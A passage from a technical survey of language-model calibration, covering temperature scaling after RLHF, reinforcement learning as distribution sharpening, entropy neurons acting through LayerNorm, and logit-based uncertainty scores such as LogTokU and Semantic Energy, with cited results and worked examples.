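Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested more directly whether a fitted temperature carries over from one dataset to another. They measured calibration on multiple-choice questions for four models that had gone through RLHF or DPO. They fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and another on separate multiple-choice questions of the same kind.

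| Model | Uncorrected | T fitted on Alpaca | T fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature from Alpaca worsened calibration for two of the models and improved it for the other two. One temperature fitted on similar questions removed about half of the calibration error for Vicuna and OLMo and more than 80% for the other two models.

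Alpaca differs from the test in format as well as subject. Its answers are mostly running text, while the test depends on a single letter, so the problem Xie and colleagues describe may explain much of the failure. A temperature might transfer better between two sets of multiple-choice questions, as it did for Kadavath and colleagues.

Jin and colleagues also tested their own method, which retrains the model to be less confident. It beat the transferred temperature for three of the four models, but it reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, while temperature scaling left accuracy unchanged.

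A higher temperature can reduce accuracy if we also use it to generate the answers. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled six answers per question from GPT-3.5 and found that higher temperatures lowered accuracy but improved AUROC. They call this an improvement in calibration, but AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A program can avoid the loss of accuracy by taking its answer from greedy decoding and using the samples only to estimate confidence, as Lamb and colleagues did in some of their tests.

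Rewording the question worked better than changing the temperature. On TriviaQA, six samples from one wording gave an AUROC of 0.790, while one sample from each of six wordings gave 0.849 without the loss of accuracy.

Cox and colleagues also compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2. With 12 samples from one wording, the base model's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.875 and the chat model's was 0.792. Spreading the samples over six wordings hardly changed the base model's score (0.881) but raised the chat model's to 0.836. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording.

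A change of scale could produce some of this damage, although the damage looks deeper than that. If the base model gives an answer 55% under one wording and 45% under another, multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 turns these into about 62% and 38%, so the wording matters more. Sharper distributions also make all 12 samples agree more often. Questions with complete agreement tie for the highest confidence, which makes it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

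### What a successful repair shows

If a single temperature restores calibration, post-training may have only rescaled the log-odds. The result doesn't prove this, because calibration error is an average over many questions, and very different sets of answers can have the same average.

Suppose a base model answers 100 two-option questions with 70% confidence each and gets 70 right. After post-training, it answers with 89% confidence and again gets 70 right, but the 30 it gets wrong are all questions the base model got right. At T = 2.5, the post-trained model's confidence returns to 70% and its calibration error is zero, like the base model's, but the two models still give different answers to 60 of the 100 questions.

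If a single temperature can't undo post-training's effect on confidence, that doesn't prove the token rankings changed. Post-training might multiply the log-odds by 2 in one context and by 5 in another without changing any token's rank. Undoing that would take a separate temperature for each context.

Post-training changes some rankings. Greedy decoding gives the same text at every temperature, so if a base model and its post-trained version give different greedy answers to the same prompt, the top token must have changed somewhere. The first change may be only stylistic, such as a polite opening phrase, but after it the two models are continuing different texts. It is still unclear how common such changes are and whether they affect the content of the answers.

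### Does reinforcement learning mostly sharpen the base model?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model little that is new and mainly concentrates probability on texts that were already likely. This is exactly true for one kind of reward.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p be the original distribution over whole texts, q the new one, r the reward for a text and λ the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize

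average of r under q − λ KL(q‖p)

If q* is the distribution proportional to p × exp(r/λ), this expression equals −λ KL(q‖q*) plus a constant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the expression is largest when q = q*.

Now let the reward be the text's own log-probability under the original model, log p. Then exp(r/λ) is p^(1/λ), and

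q* ∝ p × p^(1/λ) = p^(1 + 1/λ)

Tomihari and Sato (2026) show in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that this is the power distribution with β = 1 + 1/λ. A penalty of λ = 1/3 gives β = 4. Since λ is positive, β is always above 1, so this reward always sharpens the model's distribution.

If the reward is instead 1 for a correct text and 0 for a wrong one, q* multiplies the probability of every correct text by exp(1/λ) and then renormalizes. This adds 1/λ to the log-odds of each correct text against each wrong one, whereas the power distribution multiplies all log-odds by β. In the earlier example with the texts AC, BD and BE, where only AC is wrong, the log-probability reward with λ = 1/3 raises AC from 40% to 61%, but the correctness reward lowers it to about 3%. The correctness reward therefore reverses the order of the texts, which sharpening can't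 do.

The two rewards have similar effects only when likely texts tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato show that, as β rises, the average true reward rises if the covariance between a text's true reward and its log-probability under the power distribution is positive, and falls if it is negative. In the example the covariance is negative, so sharpening makes the answers worse.

Even perfect sharpening of the distribution over whole texts would differ from changing the token-level temperature. The resulting power distribution also favours tokens whose possible continuations are less spread out. When this reverses the order of two tokens, no temperature can restore their original order.

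The two methods give the same probabilities for the last token of a text. If post-training sharpened whole texts, a single temperature could therefore correct the model's confidence in a one-letter answer but fail on longer answers. That might partly explain why T = 2.5 worked so well in 2022, since Kadavath and colleagues mostly measured calibration on lettered options.

### The evidence for and against sharpening

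Much of the evidence concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Tomihari and Sato summarize a 2025 study in which Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models often did better than their base models when k was small but could fall behind them when k was large.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After training, it has an 80% chance on half of the problems and a 0.1% chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, it now solves 40% of them instead of 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99% and the trained model only 55%, because training made correct solutions to the other half much rarer.

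Two other second-hand findings support the same conclusion. According to Talwar and colleagues, He and colleagues found in 2025 that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, gives extra probability to texts the base model already ranks highly. Other groups improved mathematical reasoning with rewards that were barely related to correctness, or with a single training example. Such training seems unlikely to teach much new mathematics, so it more likely brings out abilities the model already had.

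However, Tomihari and Sato cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which models trained for longer beat their base models even with many attempts. The effect may therefore depend on how long training lasts, which would fit Kadavath and colleagues' warning about heavier training.

Pass@k is also an indirect test. On problems with short numerical answers, a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and this becomes more likely over hundreds of attempts. Sharpening also doesn't always lower pass@k. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards its own power distribution, β = 1.5 improved pass@k on MATH500 at large k, and only stronger sharpening reduced it.

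That training comes closest here to an experiment on pure sharpening, because the reward contained no information about correctness. Its mixed results on accuracy suggest that sharpening can produce some of the gains people associate with reinforcement learning, but they don't show that ordinary reinforcement learning works by sharpening.

Comparing the token rankings of the base and post-trained models on the same contexts would be more direct. For each context, the test would plot the tokens' log-probabilities under one model against those under the other. If post-training had changed only the temperature, the points for each context would fall on a straight line, with the same slope in every context. Straight lines with different slopes would mean that the temperature change varied by context, and points out of order would mean that post-training had changed the rankings.

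The result could depend on which model wrote the contexts, because each model has to continue sentences that it might never have started when the other model wrote the text. The two models might agree closely on text from one and much less on text from the other, so a fair test needs both kinds.

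## Can a network adjust its own temperature from within?

A developer can build a fixed temperature into a model's weights, which gives the same outputs as dividing the logits by that temperature. Some networks also contain neurons that act much like a temperature that varies with context, although switching these neurons off sometimes also changes the top token.

### Moving the temperature into the weights

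A language model computes its logits in one last step. By then it has turned the context into a vector h, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. It multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row per token, and some models also add a fixed number, or bias, for each token:

z = Wh + b

Dividing both sides by T gives

z/T = (W/T)h + b/T

So if a developer replaces W and b with W/T and b/T, the model produces the same logits as temperature scaling, apart from rounding. For example, let h be (2, 1), let b be zero, and let the rows of W for tokens A, B and C be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and 0. Halving every number in W makes them 1, 0.5 and 0, the same as temperature scaling with T = 2.

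Dividing W but not b can change the ranking. Suppose token A gets 1 from Wh and has no bias, while token B gets 0 from Wh and has a bias of 0.8. A ranks higher because its logit is 1 and B's is 0.8. Halving W alone lowers A's logit to 0.5 but leaves B's at 0.8, so B then ranks higher.

GPT-2 also uses its output matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start, so dividing that matrix by the temperature would change the model's input too. A developer can instead divide the learned parameters of the final normalization, the step just before the output matrix.

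Whether temperature belongs to the model or to the decoder (the program that turns the model's scores into text) depends on which steps we count as part of the model. If one developer halves the last matrix and another sets T = 2 in the decoder, both systems give the same probabilities in every context, but only the first developer has changed the weights. The meaning of T = 1 also depends on this choice, because setting T = 0.5 for the model with the halved matrix gives the original model's T = 1 probabilities.

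Jin and colleagues optimize the temperature together with the model's other parameters during training. They call this a generalization of temperature scaling, not temperature scaling itself. Unlike temperature scaling, which only rescales the model's final logits, training the whole model can change token rankings.

### How a neuron can act like a temperature

The neurons in question are called entropy neurons. They depend on four parts of the network:

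1. **The residual stream.** The model keeps a vector for each position in the text. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it.
2. **Neurons.** A neuron computes a single number, its activation. It multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by this number and adds the product to the residual stream.
3. **The final normalization.** After the last layer, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that doesn't subtract the average or add anything at the end. In both, the division brings the vector to a fixed length.
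4. **The unembedding matrix.** This is the matrix W, which turns the normalized vector into logits.

Adding a large component to the vector just before the normalization, in a direction that W barely responds to, mainly shrinks all the logits together. The added component makes the vector longer, so the normalization shrinks all its other components. Halving the whole vector would have almost no effect, because the normalization would restore its length.

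As a simplification, suppose normalization sets the vector's length to 1, and the vector has one useful component and one that W maps to zero. If the useful component is 3 and the other is 0, normalization scales the useful component to 1. If a neuron raises the other component to 4, the vector's length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, so normalization scales the useful component to 3/5 = 0.6. Every logit is then 0.6 times what it was, which is the same as using a temperature of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The table applies this to tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0 before the neuron changes the other component.

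| Useful component | Ignored component | Useful component after normalization | Equivalent T | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.541 | 0.297 | 0.163 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.117 |

In general, a useful component u and an ignored component n give

T = √(1 + n²/u²)

The same neuron output therefore has less effect when the rest of the vector is longer. If the useful component has length 30, an ignored component of length 4 gives a T of only about 1.009. A neuron therefore needs large output weights or a large activation to make much difference.

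A neuron can also sharpen the distribution. If the ignored component is usually 4 and the neuron's activation falls enough to remove that component, the logits grow by a factor of 1/0.6, as they would at a temperature of 0.6. This mechanism can't sharpen the distribution further once the ignored component is zero.

### Finding the neurons and switching them off

Katz and Belinkov noticed such neurons in GPT-2 in 2023, and Gurnee and colleagues rediscovered and named them in 2024. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They looked in the last layer for neurons that have large output weights but shift every token's logit by nearly the same amount. An equal shift to every logit cancels in the softmax and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since training usually penalizes large weights, the size of these weights suggests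 that the neurons have some other useful effect.

The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues broke the matrix down into 768 perpendicular directions and measured how strongly each one affects the logits. When the directions are ranked from strongest to weakest, the effect drops sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th. The entropy neurons' output weights lie almost entirely in the last dozen or so directions.

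To test whether entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, researchers compared six of them with 100 randomly chosen neurons. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average (mean ablation) and measured how much the cross-entropy loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. Then they repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the logits only directly. Fixing the divisor made little difference for the random neurons but greatly reduced the effect of the entropy neurons, so most of their effect had come through the normalization.

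Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the same explanation by removing the normalization. They replaced LayerNorm's standard deviation with a fixed number, one part of the network at a time, and trained the model further so it could adapt. With a fixed divisor, adding an ignored component no longer shrinks the rest of the vector, so entropy neurons should have no effect.

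In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three entropy neurons together lowered entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same three neurons kept their large output weights, but ablating them changed neither entropy nor loss. A control model that had LayerNorm and the same amount of extra training still showed the effect, but more weakly.

The small change in loss doesn't prove that the token rankings stayed the same, because many slight changes to a well-calibrated model's logits hardly affect its loss, not just a slight change of temperature. The result without LayerNorm is better evidence, because ablating the three neurons should still have had some effect if they had directly favoured some tokens over others.

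Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The text prints the first error as 0.0019, but it must be 0.019 because the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing three neurons probably explains only part of this, because entropy fell by about 12%. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control model lowered its entropy to that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

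Baroni and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, was an exception because ablating its top three neurons increased confidence. Lower entropy normally means higher confidence, so this sounds like the same result as in GPT-2 Medium, and it isn't clear which way GPT-2 XL's entropy moved.

### A temperature that depends on the context

Entropy neurons would add little if their activations never changed, since a fixed temperature in the weights can have nearly the same effect. Stolfo and colleagues found that the activation of one neuron in GPT-2 Small varies usefully. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's top token is right, but it prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

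The effect is clearest in repeated text. When a passage occurs twice, a model can predict the second copy with high confidence by looking up what came next in the first. Stolfo and colleagues duplicated passages of 100 tokens and found that entropy was much lower in the second copy than in the first. When they capped this neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%, which means the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence.

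Induction heads in GPT-2 Small help activate the neuron. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Disabling the most important of them greatly reduced the neuron's activation. Also disabling two others brought the activation close to its level in the first copy.

The neuron therefore works like the input-dependent temperatures that researchers fit after training, except that the model learned it during ordinary training on text.

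Training may affect whether a model has directions that entropy neurons can use. Stolfo and colleagues compared versions of Pythia 160M trained with and without dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. The unembedding matrix of the dropout version responded much less to its weakest ten or so directions than that of the other version.

### How far the effect departs from a pure temperature

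About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss came through the normalization in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models. The rest came from direct changes to the logits that differed between tokens, which a temperature can't produce. Stolfo and colleagues also counted how often ablation changed Llama-2-7B's top token over 4,000 tokens of text. Ablating the entropy neurons rarely changed it, relative to how much the ablation affected entropy.

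LayerNorm itself can make an entropy neuron's effect differ from temperature scaling. The numbers it adds at the end give each token a fixed bias, which the neuron doesn't shrink. In the earlier example, A gets 1 from the vector and B has a bias of 0.8. Multiplying the part from the vector by 0.6 lowers A to 0.6 and leaves B at 0.8, so B now ranks above A, even though the unembedding matrix maps what the neuron added to zero. This can happen in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, but not in Llama models, which have no such bias.

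In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found that ablating entropy neurons changes some greedy answers, which a change of temperature alone could not do. They gave models a false statement followed by its own first half, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally completed this with "English". After they ablated 12 neurons, fewer than 0.2% of those in the last layer, it answered "Japanese".

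Such changes were uncommon. The table shows the percentage of Phi-1.5's answers that changed category after ablation, compared with the average for 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

| Original answer | Entropy neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the prompt | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| From the model's own knowledge | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Most of the changes in the last row, 2.5 of the 3.6 percentage points, were to the answer in the prompt. The corresponding figures were 6.2% for Llama-3-8B, 3.3% for GPT-2 and 2% for Pythia-1.4B. Ablating the entropy neurons changed the category of more answers than ablating about 99% of the random sets did in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only about 92% in Pythia-1.4B and 91% in Mistral-7B.

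The fixed biases can't explain the changes in Llama-3-8B, because it has none. Its neurons must have directly affected some tokens more than others. They may also be a different kind of neuron, because Tighidet and colleagues didn't require large output weights, and the neurons they chose in this model had smaller ones than most. Even a small difference in these effects can change a greedy answer when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

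Models can also adjust their confidence in ways that, unlike temperature, can change token rankings. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. Suppose a rare token's logit is 0.5 higher than a common token's, and the common token is 100 times as frequent in ordinary text. Adding 0.2 times the natural log of its frequency to each token's logit raises the common token by 0.92 more than the rare one, which puts it ahead. They found these token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models.

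The ablation evidence covers GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with at most 8 billion parameters. It is unclear how much entropy neurons contribute to the confidence of much larger models.

### The same neurons before and after post-training

Post-training often makes models overconfident, and it might do so by changing their entropy neurons. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such a change in the weights. In the last layer of each model, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights and picked the ten that shifted all the logits most evenly. Then they counted how many of these ten neurons each base model shared with its post-trained versions.

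| Base model | Shared with the Instruct version | Shared with a version trained only on example answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9 of 10 | Not tested |

The shared neurons had also hardly changed. A measure that combines how large a neuron's output weights are with how evenly it pushes on the logits differed by less than 1% of its usual value in four of the five comparisons, and by about 2% for Llama-2-7B. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

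The overlap makes it unlikely that post-training replaces these neurons or rewrites their output weights. But a neuron's effect also depends on its activation, which Du and colleagues didn't measure. In the simplified case, a neuron that adds an ignored component of 4 has the same effect as a T of 1.67. If post-training changed the earlier layers so that the neuron added only 1, the equivalent T would be about 1.05, and the model would be more confident with the same output weights. Researchers could check this by running both models on the same text and comparing the neurons' activations. They could also set the activations in the post-trained model to the base model's values and measure how much of the overconfidence disappears.

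## What do raw logits carry that probabilities do not?

In each context, a model's raw logits carry exactly one number that its probabilities leave out. This number is log Z, the log-partition value. Each logit is the token's log-probability plus log Z:

zᵢ = log pᵢ + log Z

Several recent methods use the overall level of the logits to judge how much a model knows about a question. They have had some success, which is surprising because the usual training loss doesn't depend on that level.

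### One number per context

Suppose a model has only two tokens, and its logits are 10 and 9 in one context and 3 and 2 in another.

| Logits | Probabilities | Log-probabilities | log Z | Sum of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 | 0.731, 0.269 | −0.31, −1.31 | 10.31 | 19 |
| 3, 2 | 0.731, 0.269 | −0.31, −1.31 | 3.31 | 5 |

The probabilities are the same in both contexts, but if we treat logits as evidence, the total is 19 in the first context and 5 in the second.

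Temperature scaling doesn't need log Z, because tempering the log-probabilities gives the same result as tempering the logits, as Mattei and Loureiro showed. It does change log Z, to

log Z(β) = β log Z + log Σᵢ pᵢ^β

At T = 2, the first context's logits become 5 and 4.5, and its log Z falls from 10.31 to 5.47. The second context's log Z falls from 3.31 to 1.97. The two contexts' probabilities still match.

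### What training does to the level

The cross-entropy loss at one position is log Z minus the logit of the right token. Adding a constant to every logit changes both terms equally, so the loss stays the same. The derivative of the loss with respect to token i's logit is pᵢ − 1 for the right token and pᵢ for every other token. These derivatives sum to zero, so the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together.

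For example, suppose tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and A is the correct token. If we take one gradient step of size 1 directly on the logits, A rises by 0.335, B falls by 0.245 and C falls by 0.090. The average logit is still 1, but log Z rises from 2.41 to 2.59 because the logits are further apart.

To see why log Z can change while the average logit doesn't, we can average the equation for zᵢ over the whole vocabulary:

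log Z = average logit − average log-probability

Anyone with the full list of probabilities can work out the second term, so only the average logit is missing. If that average were the same in every context, log Z would vary only in ways that the probabilities already determine.

In a real network, training adjusts weights rather than adjusting logits directly. The average logit in a context is the average row of the output matrix W multiplied by the context's vector h, plus the average bias if there is one. Under plain gradient descent, the changes to the rows of W add up to zero, so the average row keeps its initial value. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which moves the average row towards zero because the loss gradient doesn't change it. If weight decay also applies to any biases, the average logit approaches zero in every context.

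In practice, the changes to the rows don't cancel exactly, because Adam, a very common optimizer, scales the step for each weight separately. In models that also use W to embed input tokens, such as GPT-2, training that input role also changes its rows. The average logit can therefore vary between contexts, although the final normalization limits this by controlling the length of h.

### Penalties on log Z

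A developer can control log Z directly by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + α (log Z)²

With the penalty, adding the same constant to every logit changes the loss. The penalty is smallest when log Z = 0, where every logit equals its log-probability. With α = 0.0001, it is about 0.011 for logits of 10 and 9 and 0.001 for logits of 3 and 2. Even a penalty this small can matter, because such a shift leaves cross-entropy unchanged.

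Self-normalization uses this kind of penalty to save computation. If log Z is close to zero, a token's logit approximates its log-probability, so a program can skip summing exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell real data from artificial noise, can have a similar effect. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier work that used noise-contrastive estimation to speed up language models.

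Developers of large models use the same penalty, under the name z-loss, mainly to keep training stable. If the penalty worked perfectly, the logits in both example contexts would become −0.31 and −1.31, and the difference in evidence would disappear. Anyone who uses raw logits to measure a model's knowledge therefore needs to know whether its training included this penalty.

### Reading a classifier as an energy-based model

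The idea that log Z might be informative comes partly from energy-based models, which use the Boltzmann distribution to turn energies into probabilities. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the same energy function can give either a conditional or a joint distribution, depending on which variables we normalize over.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) applies this to ordinary classifiers by treating the negative logit as the energy of an input and a label together. Normalizing over the labels for one input gives the usual softmax, while normalizing over all inputs and labels gives a joint distribution. In that distribution, an input's probability is proportional to Z and its energy is −log Z. If the two contexts in the first table were inputs to such a model, the first would be about 1,100 (e⁷) times as probable as the second.

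Training an ordinary classifier doesn't make these input probabilities accurate, because the training loss doesn't depend on them. He et al. therefore added a loss that depends on log Z when they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, on eight language-understanding tasks. Across nine test sets, average calibration error fell from 0.102 to 0.063, while average accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling lowered the error to 0.072 using a separate calibration set, which the added loss didn't require. On film reviews, the model trained with the added loss was also less confident about inputs to which it assigned lower probability, but this pattern didn't appear on every dataset.

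Other researchers have applied the idea to generating and scoring text. Wang, Che and colleagues (2022), in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*, use the next token's negative logit as an energy and add a training objective for it. *Exploring Energy-based Language Models with Different Architectures and Training Methods* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, describes scoring a whole text by summing its tokens' raw logits. That sum equals the text's log-probability plus the log Z at each token position, so it can rank texts differently than their probabilities do.

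Energy scores use −log Z to flag unfamiliar inputs. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Liu and colleagues as evidence that logits are significantly higher for inputs like the training data than for unfamiliar ones. If that also holds for language models, low logits might indicate that a model lacks knowledge.

### LogTokU

A low probability for the top token can mean that a model has learned too little to answer or that it has learned several good answers. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted LLaMA-2 to name a president. The most probable name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377, and many other names would also have been right. They argue that the model has learned several answers when several tokens have high logits, and little about the question when all logits are low.

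Their score, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits at each position and treats them as the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, and it becomes more concentrated as its parameters grow. LogTokU combines two measures:

- **Epistemic uncertainty**, meant to reflect missing knowledge, is K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1).
- **Aleatoric uncertainty**, meant to reflect real variety in what could come next, is the average entropy of the sets of probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution describes.

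A token's reliability is 1 divided by the product of its epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties. For logits of 10 and 9, epistemic uncertainty is 2/21 ≈ 0.095, aleatoric uncertainty is 0.666 and reliability is 15.8. For logits of 3 and 2, the values are 2/7 ≈ 0.286, 0.583 and 6.0. Both pairs of logits give the same probabilities, but even their aleatoric uncertainties differ.

Ma, Chen and colleagues tested LogTokU on TruthfulQA, scoring each answer by the average reliability of its least reliable tokens. They marked the answers with BLEURT, a program that compares an answer with reference answers, and separately with a language model as judge. The table gives AUROC for LogTokU and ordinary next-token entropy.

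| Model | Entropy, BLEURT | LogTokU, BLEURT | Entropy, judge | LogTokU, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.591 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.725 | 0.798 | 0.590 | 0.619 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.691 | 0.718 | 0.563 | 0.567 |
| LLaMA3-3B | 0.686 | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.611 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.553 | 0.610 |

LogTokU beat entropy every time, but its average advantage was only about half as large with the language model as judge. The advantage also depends on how many tokens count towards an answer's score. For LLaMA2-13B with BLEURT, LogTokU scored 0.798 and entropy 0.725 when averaged over the 25 least reliable tokens, but 0.691 and 0.688 when averaged over all tokens.

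Ma, Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that logits should reflect knowledge, offering a proof that the sum of the K largest logits grows during training. In the earlier step with A, B and C, the two largest logits do gain 0.090 in total, but C's logit falls by the same amount. The top tokens have only moved further from the rest, which the probabilities also reflect. The proof also assumes that the right token is one of the top K. If C were the right token, the same step would lower the combined logits of A and B by 0.910.

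In their other argument, they split cross-entropy into a loss that treats logits as evidence and a term that constrains them. Adding the same constant to every logit changes each part, but the changes cancel because the parts add up to cross-entropy, which the shift doesn't affect. The split therefore adds no pressure toward any particular overall logit level.

The LogTokU paper acknowledges that the method doesn't work for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's probabilities, because the smaller model's logits lose the strength of the evidence. By the same reasoning, ordinary training shouldn't preserve that strength either, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged, whether the target is a single token or a full set of probabilities.

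### Later tests of LogTokU

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) compared LogTokU with the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. They also trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal vectors to predict whether an answer is right. The probe in this table averages the vectors of several tokens, and all figures are AUROC.

| Model | Questions | Log-probability | LogTokU | Probe |
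|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b | TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.541 | 0.734 |
| Fanar1-9b | TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.683 | 0.765 |
| Fanar1-9b | Math | 0.757 | 0.666 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 0.635 | 0.565 | 0.699 |
| Gemma3-12B | TruthfulQA | 0.545 | 0.489 | 0.733 |
| Gemma3-12B | TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.818 |
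| Gemma3-12B | Math | 0.683 | 0.791 | 0.786 |

LogTokU beat the average log-probability in only two of the nine cases. (The text describes LogTokU's result for Gemma on TruthfulQA favourably, but that score, 0.489, is below chance, so the description probably refers to the mathematics result.) The probe beat both in seven cases, but it had the advantage of learning from labelled answers.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla also gave the models false background information for questions they could usually answer. The models often switched to a wrong answer, while LogTokU's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low or fell. This weakens the claim that high logits reflect knowledge from training, because a false sentence in the prompt can also produce them.

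*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to LogTokU. On TriviaQA, LogTokU had an AUROC of 0.752 for Qwen3-32B, against 0.666 for entropy. For LLaMA2-70B, it was ahead on both TruthfulQA (0.722 against 0.673) and TriviaQA (0.644 against 0.593). On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it was slightly behind entropy for both models. Most of these figures have a reported spread of 3 to 5 percentage points, which is as large as several of the gains. Two people who worked on LogTokU also co-wrote this paper.

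I give more weight to Zhou, Medina and Chawla's results because they didn't develop LogTokU. Together, the tests suggest that LogTokU helps for some models and questions but is not reliably better than ordinary probabilities.

### Semantic Energy

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones in those cases. Ma, Pan and colleagues found that such agreement is weak evidence of correctness on some datasets. When all of Qwen3-8B's answers to a question from CSQA, a set of Chinese factual questions, had the same meaning, they were wrong about 44% of the time.

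The alternative, Semantic Energy, still groups the answers by meaning but scores each group from raw logits. It averages the negative logits of the tokens in each answer, adds up these averages over the group and divides by the total number of samples. Lower energy is supposed to mean a more reliable answer. The table gives AUROC for all questions and for those where every sample had the same meaning.

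| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic Energy, all | Semantic entropy, same meaning | Semantic Energy, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.658 |

Semantic Energy did better than semantic entropy, the only baseline, in every case, but this doesn't show that log Z helped. The average logit of an answer's tokens is their average log-probability plus the average log Z. The log-probabilities alone could break the ties between unanimous answers, since a model can answer each of two questions consistently but give those answers very different probabilities.

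To justify using raw logits, Ma, Pan and colleagues imagine a different normalizer that covers every possible next token in the real world, and assume it is constant. Each logit would then be the log of a kind of absolute probability, plus a constant. Nobody can compute this normalizer, so the assumption needs experimental support.

### Changing the scores without changing the model's predictions

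The main objection to both methods is that someone can change the scores they produce by any amount without affecting any prediction. One way is to add the same vector v to every row of W, which shifts every logit by the dot product of v and h, an amount that depends on the context.

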